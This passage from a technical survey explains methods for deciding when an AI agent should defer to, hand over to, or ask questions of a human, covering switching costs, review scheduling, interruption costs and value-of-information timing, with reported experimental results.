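| Method of Mozannar and Sontag | 6.37 (47%) | −15.16 (1%) | 3.82 (29%) | 4.73 (42%) |

In the artificial task, the method gets more reward than the expert does alone while deferring on only half the steps. It can do this because the system is better than the expert in some states. In the first HIV test, it does about as well as the expert (the margins of error overlap) while deferring on a third of the steps. The version that considers only the immediate reward defers on 53% of steps in that test but gets a third less reward, so the timing of deferrals matters more there than their frequency.

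Looking ahead helps less in the diabetes simulator, where the version that considers only the immediate reward does as well, within the margin of error, as the one that plans ahead. A wrong insulin dose soon shows up in the patient's blood sugar, so there is less to gain from planning. Accounting for the patient's changing physiology matters more. The version that assumes nothing changes defers at every step and does no better than the expert.

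Using 200 sets of probabilities instead of one makes almost no difference in the two simulations, where data are plentiful. In the first HIV test, it raises the total from 9.31 to 14.79. However, the HIV results are the least certain because nobody treated new patients according to these policies. The researchers instead estimated the rewards with a model fitted to the records, and they acknowledge that a biased model would bias the comparison.

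The tuning may also have favoured the new method. The table shows each method's best result, and the researchers tried 66 combinations of c and τ for their own method but only 11 values of the fee for the method of Madras and colleagues. The extra tuning is unlikely to explain the largest gaps, such as 14.79 against 3.33, but it could explain some of the smaller ones.

### Three assumptions

**The system's policy stays fixed.** Joshi and colleagues consider a hospital that receives a finished treatment policy and may not be allowed to retrain it. Their method learns when to overrule that policy but doesn't change it. If a developer later updates the system, the old deferral policy may hand over where the new system is good and let it act where it has become worse. The records used for learning also have to cover the actions the system would take. If no clinician ever prescribed a certain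 combination of drugs, the records can't show what that combination does.

The calculation assumes that after a deferral, the human acts exactly as clinicians did in the historical records. According to the paper, the method could allow for some variation, but large departures would need a different model. A real clinician might act differently because the system called them in, or might make more mistakes that day. No human took over from the system in any of these experiments.

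Every deferral has the same cost in the model, whether the request comes at 3 a.m. or noon and whether it is the first or the tenth of the day. The model also has no delay between the request and the human's action.

The method is also hard to apply to a language-model agent. It has to compare A and D in every state at every step, which is easy with 8 states or 13 levels of blood sugar. But in the quarterly report task, the state includes every file and every sentence of the draft, and no two runs pass through quite the same states.

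### Handing over one step or all the rest

In Sequential Learning-to-Defer, the human decides a single step and then returns control. An agent could instead hand over the rest of the task. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, study both options for models that produce output piece by piece, such as text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *token-level deferral*, an expert supplies single tokens and the model continues from there. In *one-time deferral*, the expert takes over and finishes the sequence. Earlier learning-to-defer methods pass on the entire output, even if only one part of it is doubtful.

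The token-level rule uses the text so far to compare the model's expected error on the next token with the cost of asking. It doesn't explicitly count the benefit to later tokens. The one-time rule picks the handover point from the input alone, so it can't react if the work starts to go wrong, but its training takes the quality of the whole result into account.

Rayan and Tewari tested both token-level and one-time deferral on news summaries of up to 20 tokens, with a small language model as the system and a larger one as the expert. They measured how quickly the error fell as more tokens were deferred, compared with deferring at random. Token-level deferral improved on random deferral by 7.6%, about half of the 15.5% that a perfect choice would achieve. One-time deferral improved on random deferral by 2.4%, and the best method for deferring whole summaries by 0.4%, but both figures varied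 so much between runs that the true improvements could be zero.

In the other test, the system had to find a short round trip through 50 cities, and the expert was an optimisation program. It can complete a half-finished route but can't efficiently choose just the next city, so token-level deferral was impractical. One-time deferral improved on random choice by 11.5%, compared with 6.2% for the best method that defers whole routes. Whether to hand over one step or the rest of the task may therefore depend on what the expert can do. For example, an accountant can check a single entry in the accounts, but a lawyer who has to sign a contract may insist on drafting all of it.

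Rules with fewer handover points did better than rules that let the model hand over at every possible position, especially for the summaries. This is probably because neighbouring positions lead to nearly the same result and are hard to tell apart.

*TRIM* (Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solves maths problems step by step, and another model scores each step for correctness. If a step scores too low, a much stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrites it. In the standard version the small model then continues, while in the alternative the strong model writes everything that follows. The researchers measured how many tokens the strong model had to write to close 95% of the accuracy gap between the two models, as a share of what it would write solving every problem alone.

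| Set of maths problems | Rewriting single steps | Taking over the rest |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 25% | 39% |
| AIME | 43% | 68% |
| OlympiadBench | 47% | 66% |
| Minerva Math | 35% | 60% |

In all four sets, rewriting single steps takes fewer tokens from the strong model than having it take over. This seems to be because one wrong step often ruins a solution that the small model could otherwise finish. At a medium threshold on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the small model needed the strong model's help to solve 49 problems, and in 37 of these the strong model rewrote no more than three steps. With the lower target of closing half of the gap, the advantage nearly disappears on AIME but stays large on the other three sets. On AIME, the strong model had to write 23% of its usual tokens when rewriting single steps and 25% when taking over. On MATH-500, the figures were 9% and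 25%.

Si, Lee and Bastani (2026), in *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning*, define a router that can move from a small model to a larger one but not back. On MATH-500, it reached 82.8% accuracy with 41% less computation than the larger model, which scored 79.6% on its own. An earlier method that rewrites single steps reached 79.8% with slightly less computation. On OmniMath, a harder set, the earlier method was more accurate, at 30.0% against 29.1%, but used slightly more computation. The earlier method also relied on a separately trained scoring model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the type of handover. Still, the results show that handing over the rest of the task can be competitive when the handover is well timed.

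### Planning with three states

Kapoor and colleagues also found a way to plan ahead without listing every state of a written solution. They sort partial solutions into three classes: those that are correct so far, those where only the latest step is wrong and the strong model can still fix it, and those that an earlier error has already ruined. They assume that a ruined solution stays ruined, just as an error in the five-step example ends all further reward.

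The router can't observe these classes because the scoring model makes mistakes, so it keeps a probability for each class and updates it after every score. A planning program then weighs the fee for a rewrite against the chance that the final answer will be correct. Unlike a threshold on the latest score, the program can stop requesting rewrites once the solution probably can't be fixed.

On MATH-500, the planner needed 18% of the strong model's usual tokens to close 95% of the accuracy gap, while the threshold needed 25%. On AIME, the planner needed 28% and the threshold 43%. Part of this gain may come from handling unreliable scores better rather than from looking ahead. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately degraded the scores and compared the threshold with a router trained by trial and error. With the degraded scores, the threshold needed 83% of the strong model's usual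 tokens on OlympiadBench, and the trained router needed 45%.

These results may not apply to human experts. *TRIM* measures the strong model's work only by what it writes, on the grounds that reading along while the small model works takes little compute. An accountant who has to rewrite step 23 of the quarterly report must first understand the previous 22. Suppose catching up takes ten minutes each time and completing a step takes two. Fixing three separate steps then takes 36 minutes, whereas taking over the last ten takes 30.

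## How the cost of human involvement enters the policy

The ten minutes the accountant needs to catch up are a *switching cost*, incurred each time control changes hands. The two minutes per step are a cost of holding control, which grows for as long as the accountant stays. A constant fee per deferral can't separate the two, because it is the same for ten consecutive steps as for ten scattered ones.

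Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, give each cost its own term. The total cost of a task with L steps is

C = Σ [ e(sₜ, aₜ) + k(dₜ) + x(dₜ, dₜ₋₁) ], summed over t = 1 to L

Here dₜ is whoever has control at step t, whether human or machine. The first term is the environment cost, meaning the damage an action does in a given state. The second is the cost of having dₜ in control for that step. The third is the switching cost, which is zero if control doesn't change. Designers can raise the human's control cost to get more automation, or raise the switching cost to get fewer handovers.

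### Who has control now

Suppose the accountant would prevent an expected six minutes of rework by doing step 23, and no later step needs a human. If the agent has control, bringing in the accountant takes 10 + 2 = 12 minutes, so the agent should do the step itself. If the accountant is already working on the report, the step takes them two more minutes, so they should do it. The best choice differs even though the task is in the same state. When switching control takes time, a deferral policy therefore has to depend on who had control at the previous step.

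The same reasoning shows when a person should stay in control between two steps that need them. Suppose the human does no worse than the system on the g steps in between. Keeping the human costs g × k. Handing control back and fetching the human again costs two switches. The human should therefore stay if

g × k < 2x

where x is the cost of one switch. If the two directions have different costs, their sum replaces 2x. For the accountant, handing back is free and catching up takes ten minutes, so they should stay through any gap shorter than five steps.

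Suppose steps 31, 33 and 40 of the quarterly report need the accountant. Under the holding rule, the accountant stays for step 32, leaves after step 33 and returns for step 40. This takes 16 + 12 = 28 minutes, compared with 36 for three separate visits and 30 if the accountant takes over the last ten steps. If the human is better than the system during the gap, the benefit per step is subtracted from k, and the human should stay longer. If the human is worse, the extra loss is added to k.

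An agent often doesn't know how long the gap will be. It could keep the accountant until the waiting steps add up to ten minutes, then release the accountant. If the accountant is needed again, this never takes more than twice the time it would have taken had the agent known the length of the gap. The ten minutes are wasted if the accountant isn't needed again.

### Learning whom to trust with control

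To compute the best switching policy, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues use a *two-layer MDP*. In the first layer, the switching policy chooses who gets control based on the current state and who had control last. This choice incurs the control cost and any switching cost. The chosen human or machine then picks an action according to its own policy. In the second layer, that action incurs the environment cost and leads to the next state.

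Splitting the step in two lets the system learn about people and about the world separately. Drivers may steer differently when there is a stone ahead, but where the car ends up after steering left depends on the road and is the same for every driver.

The learning algorithm UCRL2-MC starts without the probabilities of each driver's actions in each state or of where those actions lead. It estimates a range of plausible values for both by counting the actions and outcomes it observes. Before each new run of the task, it uses backward induction to find the policy with the lowest cost under the most favourable probabilities in those ranges. Assuming favourable probabilities leads it to try drivers for which it has little data. If a driver does badly in a state, the new data narrow the range and the algorithm stops choosing that driver there.

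The paper measures learning by *regret*, the total extra cost compared with a policy chosen with all the probabilities known from the start. With high probability, the regret of UCRL2-MC grows no faster than about the square root of the number of steps. If the number of steps quadruples, the bound on total regret doubles, so the bound on average regret per step halves. For a single team of one human and one machine, this guarantee is somewhat weaker than that of UCRL2, the standard algorithm it builds on. UCRL2-MC has the advantage when there are several teams, because they can pool what they learn about the road. The bound for UCRL2 grows in proportion to the number of teams, while the largest part of the bound for UCRL2-MC grows only with the square root of that number.

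The experiment uses a simple simulation of a three-lane road. A car moves forward ten rows and can steer left, right or straight ahead. The penalty is 0 for driving on a road cell, 2 for grass, 4 for stone and 10 for hitting another car. On an empty road, 70% of cells are clear and none contain cars, so a driver who chose lanes blindly would incur an average penalty of 0.8 per row. In heavy traffic, one cell in five contains a car and the average is 2.8.

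The researchers trained the machine only on roads that start without traffic. The simulated human estimates the cost of each cell ahead with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2, then heads for the cell with the lowest estimated cost. The human would choose grass over clear road about 24% of the time, but a car over clear road only about once in 5,000 decisions. This explains why the human is worse than the machine on an empty road and better in traffic.

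After enough runs, UCRL2-MC learned to leave the machine in control in light traffic and switch to the human when traffic got heavier. When the costs of control and switching were set to zero, it gave the human control more often. Over 20,000 runs with one team, it did about as well as UCRL2, and both did far better than the human or the machine alone. With ten teams whose human drivers differed in skill, it clearly beat UCRL2 within 5,000 runs.

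5,000 runs is a lot to ask of a real person, and the humans in these runs never got tired or changed how they drove after a handover. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that real people often do drive differently after one. If a driver needs a few seconds to readjust to the road, the first steps after a switch are riskier than the rest, and a fixed switching cost represents this only roughly.

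### When a takeover may fail

In the driving model, the human always gets control when the policy calls for it. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, drop this assumption for *overrides*, where a human takes control without a request from the system. An override succeeds only with probability p, the likelihood that the person steps in. Someone who is tired or trusts the system too much has a low p.

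Let Δ be the future cost that human control would save, h the human's cost of a takeover, a the system's cost of requesting one, and p the probability that an override succeeds. In a simplified version that replaces the paper's matrices with single numbers, an override gains pΔ − h on average, because the human incurs h whether or not it succeeds. A handover that both sides agree on always succeeds and gains Δ − h − a. Overriding is therefore better than doing nothing once Δ exceeds h/p, and an agreed handover is better than overriding once Δ exceeds a/(1 − p). The first threshold is below the second only if p is greater than h/(h + a).

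In the paper's simulation, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2, so an override can be the best choice only if p is above 0.6. For an attentive person with p = 0.7, an override is best when Δ is between 0.43 and 0.67, and an agreed handover is best above that. If p is 0.3, an override is never the best choice, and the system should ask for a handover once Δ exceeds h + a = 0.5 rather than rely on the person to notice the problem. Under the theorem as printed, the system would hand over at 0.29 in this case. That would be a mistake according to the paper's cost table, because the handover costs 0.5 and saves only 0.29.

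Banik and Hovakimyan tested their policy on a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, which had to descend to a target height in 30 steps. One control program represented the human and made fast but high-cost corrections, while another represented the autonomous system. They set p to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the descent and 0.4 near the end.

| Who has control | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
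|---|---|---|---|
| Always the system | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Always the human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| The human whenever the tracking error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| The calculated policy | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The calculated policy costs 6% less than permanent human control and 11% less than permanent autonomy. The paper's conclusion reports savings of 35% and 47%, which these figures don't support. Calling the human whenever the error got large was worse than never switching at all, which may be the more useful result. That rule ignored the cost of switching and the chance that the human wouldn't respond. However, this was only one rule with one threshold, and no real person took part.

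### A price or a budget

With a fixed penalty per deferral, nobody knows in advance how many questions the agent will ask. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each one a deferral would save between 0 and 10 units, with every amount equally likely. If the penalty is 5 units, the agent asks only when deferring would save more than that. It asks five questions on average, but in about 5% of runs it asks eight or more. A controller who has time for only three questions may prefer to set a *budget*.

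Within a budget, the opportunity cost of asking a question now is its *shadow price*:

λ = W(b, n) − W(b − 1, n)

Here b is the number of questions left, n is the number of steps after the present one, and W is the expected total saving from using the questions as well as possible on those steps. The agent should ask now if the saving at this step is greater than λ. Backward induction gives the following shadow prices for the ten-step task:

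| Questions left | 10 steps to go | 5 steps to go | 2 steps to go | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |

At the first step, the agent should use a question on a deferral that saves 7 if it has three questions left, but not if it has only one or two. The shadow price of a question falls as the end approaches, and at the last step the agent should use any remaining question, however small the saving. If answering minor questions would keep the controller from more important work, the agent should also subtract a penalty for each question from the saving, and compute the shadow price from what remains.

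In a long task where the system may ask many questions, the shadow price hardly changes until near the end. With 300 questions allowed over 1,000 steps of this kind, it stays close to 7, so a fixed price of 7 would work almost as well as the budget. The choice between a fixed price and a budget matters most when few questions are allowed.

People may also answer less carefully when they get too many questions, which is another reason to limit the number. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that the quality of review can fall when approval requests are too frequent or leave too little time. If so, the tenth question of the day costs more than the first because it gets a worse answer, and a constant fee per question does not reflect this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, risk level and period. If requests exceed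 it, the company should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Each of these responses has a cost, so the limit implicitly puts a cost on requests that exceed it.

A company could also set a reliability target and have humans review as many cases as it takes to meet it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed humans to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. Presumably the second was better at identifying which of its answers were doubtful. A buyer who compared only the systems' accuracy would miss a difference of almost 100 reviews per 1,000 cases.

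### How often to review

A company that can't estimate the value of a deferral at every step can still schedule reviews at regular intervals. Suppose a review takes C hours and the agent makes an error every M hours on average. Suppose also that nobody notices an error until the next review, after which the agent has to redo the whole interval.

If the interval has length τ, the reviews cost C/τ per hour of work. As long as τ is much shorter than M, the chance of an error in an interval is about τ/M. Such an error costs τ hours of rework, or τ/M per hour of work on average. The total overhead is therefore about

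C/τ + τ/M

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is lowest when the two are equal, at

τ = √(CM)

If each review takes five minutes and the agent makes an error every ten hours, the best interval between reviews is √(5 × 600), or about 55 minutes. Reviews and rework then each add about 9%, so the total overhead is about 18%. If the agent became four times as reliable, the best interval would only double, and the overhead would halve.

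The formula gives an hour of the agent's time the same weight as an hour of the reviewer's. If the reviewer's time is worth ten times as much, C becomes 50 minutes, and the best interval is almost three hours. Close to a deadline, though, the time lost to rework may matter more than the reviewer's time.

Engineers have used a similar formula for computers for fifty years (*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, 2024). A long computation periodically saves its state, at a *checkpoint*, so that it doesn't have to start over after a crash. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young derived the interval √(2CM), where C is the time to save the state and M is the average time between failures. The factor of 2 arises because the computer detects a crash at once, so it loses only half an interval of work on average. For an IBM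 machine that failed about every 15 hours and took 15 seconds to save its state, Young calculated an interval of 21 minutes.

When an agent picks the wrong ledger, the mistake is closer to what computer scientists call a *silent error* than to a crash. A silent error, such as a corrupted number in memory, goes unnoticed until someone checks. *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2014) extends Young's formula to these errors by verifying the data before each checkpoint. It also considers extra verifications between checkpoints, which find an error sooner and leave less work to redo.

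Saving work takes little effort for most agents, but verifying it takes much more because a person has to do it. An agent could save its work after every step and, once the reviewer finds the first mistake, restart from just before it. It would then redo only half an interval on average, as in Young's case. The best interval would be 77 minutes and the overhead would be 13%, plus the time needed to find the mistake.

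### Where the review formula fails

The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error. Suppose instead that each review catches only a share q of the errors, and that the agent must redo all work done since a caught error. Catching an error then takes 1/q reviews on average, so the rework term becomes τ/(qM) and the best interval √(qCM). If reviewers catch half of the errors, the best interval falls from 55 minutes to 39, and the overhead rises from 18% to 26%. Some errors from the last intervals will also remain in the finished work.

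Shorter reviews might make up for this. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2015) study this trade-off for computers in *Which Verification for Soft Error Detection?*, where error detectors differ in how long they take and what share of errors they find. By the formula above, a one-minute skim every 17 minutes that catches half of all errors has an overhead of 12%, compared with 18% for a full five-minute review every 55 minutes.

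But this calculation assumes that each new skim has the same chance of catching an error that earlier ones missed, and people tend to overlook the same thing twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 participants oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their reviews but missed silent defects because their generic checks weren't suited to finding them. Repeating those checks wouldn't help much.

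The error rate may not be constant either. Young noted that failures cluster in practice, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. If an agent misunderstood what counts as revenue, correcting one figure won't stop it from getting the next one wrong. A reviewer who has just found an error should come back sooner than the interval the formula gives.

Finally, the formula only works for errors that the agent can fix by redoing work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if deploying a program is irreversible, a checkpoint after deployment can only document the result. An irreversible step needs a review beforehand, whatever the regular interval between checkpoints.

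### Reviews that take longer as the work grows

If the time for a review depends only on the amount of work since the last one, the best interval stays the same, because reading each page once takes equally long under any schedule. But a reviewer often has to reread the whole draft to judge the latest part, so late reviews take longer than early ones.

*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) works out the best schedule for a fixed number of reviews. In its model, the agent's output drifts further from what the person wants at every step after a review. Each review resets the drift and removes part of the error in the work so far. If reviews cost nothing, the gaps before each review should be equal, give or take one step. If the cost of a review grows with the length of the draft, each gap should be at least as long as the one before. If the cost grows fast enough,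 all the reviews should come right at the start.

Suppose the controller can review the quarterly report three times during its forty steps, each review halves the error in the work it covers, and the expected error grows by one unit per step after a review. If reviews carry no penalty, the controller should review after steps 12, 24 and 35. If each review carries a penalty of one unit for each step the controller has to read, the best schedule is to review after steps 9, 20 and 33.

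Luo and Ding also ran two experiments with ten stages and three reviews. In one, a language model wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers. In the other, it built ten web pages. Other language models served as the reviewer, which had information about what the result should look like, and the judge, which scored the result from 1 to 10. The cost of a review was the length of the draft in the first experiment and the number of completed stages in the second.

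| Reviews after stages | Related work: tokens read | Related work: quality | Web pages: cost | Web pages: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 | 14 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 | 24 | 6.58 |

Reviews clearly helped in both experiments. In the related-work experiment, their timing made no measurable difference to quality, so the early schedules did better only because the reviewer had less to read. Timing mattered more in the web-page experiment, where three late reviews cost the most and achieved less than most other schedules.

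The experiments are a weak test of the theorem. In four of the five schedules with reviews, including the one the paper calls uniform, no gap is shorter than the one before it. Only the late schedule breaks this pattern, so the best-performing schedule was almost certain to agree with the theorem.

### What checking costs real users

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied people to measure how long reviews take. They first watched eight participants supervise commercial agents. After a task, most participants checked the result. If something was wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning, told the agent how to fix the first mistake, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers assigned a time to each of four parts: confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redoing.

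Their model uses these times and the agent's success rate at each step to choose where the user should check. For each possible next check, it adds up the confirmation time, the expected time for diagnosis, correction and redoing, and the lowest expected time for the rest of the task. Backward induction finds the schedule with the lowest total expected time. Unlike √(CM), this method allows steps to differ. In one five-step example, the success rates are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every check, diagnosis and redo takes one unit of time per step. Once the user has checked step 1, the model schedules further checks after steps 2, 3 and 5, so only steps 4 and 5 are checked together.

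In the main study, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with checks on the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 39 participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% longer when the mistake came late.

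The savings would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the agent made a mistake in every run compared. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no mistake, and extra checks would only add time to those.

Confirmation took up 13% of the total time and diagnosis 9%. The rest was the agent's work, including what it had to redo. Checks were 38% shorter on average with the model's schedule, since users only had to consider the most recent steps. But the participants had nothing else to do while the agent worked, so the study measured the time spent checking the agent and not the disruption of being pulled away from another task.

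### What interruptions cost

Long before AI agents existed, researchers studied how interruptions harm people. *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) reports that interruptions typically make people slower and more error-prone and worsen their mood, and that waiting for a better moment reduces the harm.

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey predicted how much mental effort each point in a task required and used those predictions to choose when to interrupt people. The timing affected how people felt and how favourably they viewed the system that interrupted them. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that people were more likely to forget what they were doing if an instant message came early in a search than if it came late. How much a question disrupts the controller thus depends on what the controller is doing,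 which the agent usually can't see.

The time a controller needs to get back into their own work after a review can change which kind of review is best. If they need four minutes, the one-minute skim takes five minutes in total and the full review takes nine. The overhead is then 26% for skims and 24% for full reviews, so the full review becomes the better choice, at an interval of about 73 minutes.

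A company can estimate most of these quantities from its own records. The time between opening a request and answering it gives the reading time, and the time until the person resumes their earlier work gives part of the interruption cost. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests planting known errors among the requests to measure what share of them reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and find six real ones in 100 hours of the agent's work, the agent probably made about ten, or one every ten hours. This assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

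A rough estimate of how long a review takes is good enough for scheduling reviews. If a review takes ten minutes rather than the five the company assumed, reviewing every 55 minutes gives an overhead of 27%, barely more than the 26% at the best interval. An error in the assumed fee per deferral can matter much more when many steps are alike. If consulting the accountant about an invoice costs 10 instead of 5, an agent that still assumes 5 will defer all forty invoices, and the company will pay 400 to save 240.

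## When in a long task a question is worth asking

An agent that is missing a fact has to decide whether the fact is worth interrupting someone for and, in a long task, when to ask.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the controller wants a report on the second quarter. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that this means the calendar quarter and a 30% chance that it means the company's fiscal quarter, which covers different months. A report on the right months is worth 100, and a report on the wrong ones is worth nothing. If the agent doesn't ask, it should choose the calendar quarter, for an expected value of 70. A reliable answer would raise that to 100, a gain of 30, so if asking subtracts 5, the agent should ask.

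The agent may also be unsure whether the controller prefers blue or green charts. If each has a 50% chance and the wrong colour lowers the report's value by 2, an answer is worth only 1 on average, so the agent should pick a colour without asking. A rule based on confidence alone would favour asking about the colour over asking about the quarter, because the agent is less certain about the colour.

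Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this comparison into a procedure for language models. The agent's belief b gives a probability to each thing θ that the user might want, and U(θ, a) is the utility of action a in that case. Acting now is worth

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), summed over θ

and the value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b), summed over the possible answers y

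Here p(y) is the probability of answer y, and b_y is the agent's belief after hearing it. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking. It then repeats the calculation with its new belief, and acts once no question is worth asking.

An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose the controller replies from memory and is right 90% of the time. The question about the quarter is then worth 20 instead of 30. If the controller is right only 70% of the time, the question is worth nothing. The reply "calendar" would confirm the choice the agent already planned to make, and "fiscal" would make the two meanings equally likely, so the report would still be worth 70 on average.

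In practice, the language model has to supply all these probabilities itself. It estimates what the user wants, simulates how the user would answer, and updates its estimate after each simulated answer. Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They compared it with alternatives such as asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence reached a threshold. The table gives the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mix of animal guessing and diagnosis.

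| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The comparison favors the alternative to the rule, because the researchers chose the best of nine settings at each cost. But in the last row the rule did worse than asking nothing, which was the best alternative and scores 0. An agent with accurate probabilities asks only when it expects a net gain, so on average it should never score below 0. Unless the negative score is due to chance, the model overestimated what it would learn. Its probabilities were indeed less accurate for diagnosis, where a correct answer earned ten times as much as in the animal game.

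These experiments also gave the agent a fixed list of questions, whereas an agent writing a report has to think of the question first. And the task ended once the agent acted, so it could not start work and ask later.

### How the value falls as the work goes on

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose a simple model of what waiting costs. As the agent works without the missing information, it commits itself to a guess. If C(t) is the share of the affected work that it has already done by step t, the value of an answer is at most

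VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

Suppose that steps 5 to 24 of the quarterly report depend on which months it covers, and that asking which months is worth 30 at the start. The answer is still worth up to 30 after step 4, but at most 15 after step 14 and nothing after step 24. If asking has a downside of 5, it can be worthwhile as late as after step 20, when the answer is worth at most 6.

The paper defines C(t) slightly differently, as the share of the steps taken so far that depend on the missing information. Taken literally, this would make an answer worthless after the first step if that step depended on the information. The example therefore uses the share of all dependent steps that the agent has already taken.

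In the model, the agent can't undo committed work, but in practice it often can. Suppose each redone step reduces the payoff by 1. If the agent gets an answer after step 14, it can redo ten steps and save the report in the 30% of cases where it guessed wrong. The answer is worth 30 − 0.3 × 10 = 27, far above the model's maximum of 15. So the limit applies to work that can't be undone or isn't worth redoing, and otherwise exaggerates the urgency of asking.

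Gulati and colleagues predict that the decline depends on what information is missing. The *goal*, meaning what the agent should produce, and the *context*, such as company jargon, affect almost every step, so the agent commits to a guess about them early. An *input*, such as the location of a file, affects only the steps that use it. A *constraint* is a rule or threshold, and an agent that learns of one late may have to rework earlier steps.

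If the agent waits to ask, it may find the answer on its own, a benefit the formula leaves out. For example, last year's report might show that the company uses fiscal quarters. So the best time to ask is often after a quick look through the files but before starting the work that depends on the answer.

### Testing the timing

To measure these curves, researchers need tasks that lack a known piece of information. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates them by removing information from complete tasks. A language model splits a task's instructions into separate pieces of information and rates how much an agent needs each piece and how easily the agent could guess it. The researchers then delete one or two pieces, and agents attempt the shortened task several times. If the agents always fail, the gap is *outcome-critical*. If they sometimes succeed but their results vary, it is *divergent*,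 and if they reliably succeed, it is *benign*. The researchers discard a task if the deletion turned it into a different valid one, as when "users between 18 and 34" becomes "users".

They produced 285 tasks from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short jobs using software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software). Replacing a detail with vague wording such as "the file" could hurt agents' performance more than deleting it, because the agents often confidently assumed the wrong thing instead of noticing that information was missing.

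Gulati and colleagues took 84 of these tasks and supplied the missing information partway through, in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask questions, so the experiment measured the value of an answer regardless of whether the agent would have noticed the gap. The message came 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, based on how many actions the same model needed with complete instructions. In two other conditions, the agent had the information from the start or never received it.

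GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted tasks from all three benchmarks, while DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas. Each model made three attempts per task in each condition, for a total of over 6,000 runs. The table shows the share of task–model pairs in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Pairs | Never | Known from start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
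|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 23 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
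| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

On MCP-Atlas, the timing of an answer has the clearest effect when the missing information is about the goal. An answer 10% of the way through the task is almost as good as complete instructions, while an answer at 70% is no better than none. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and all three models whose runs the paper describes chose the wrong format by default. When they learned the right format halfway through, two of them had to discard three to five actions. When the answer came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

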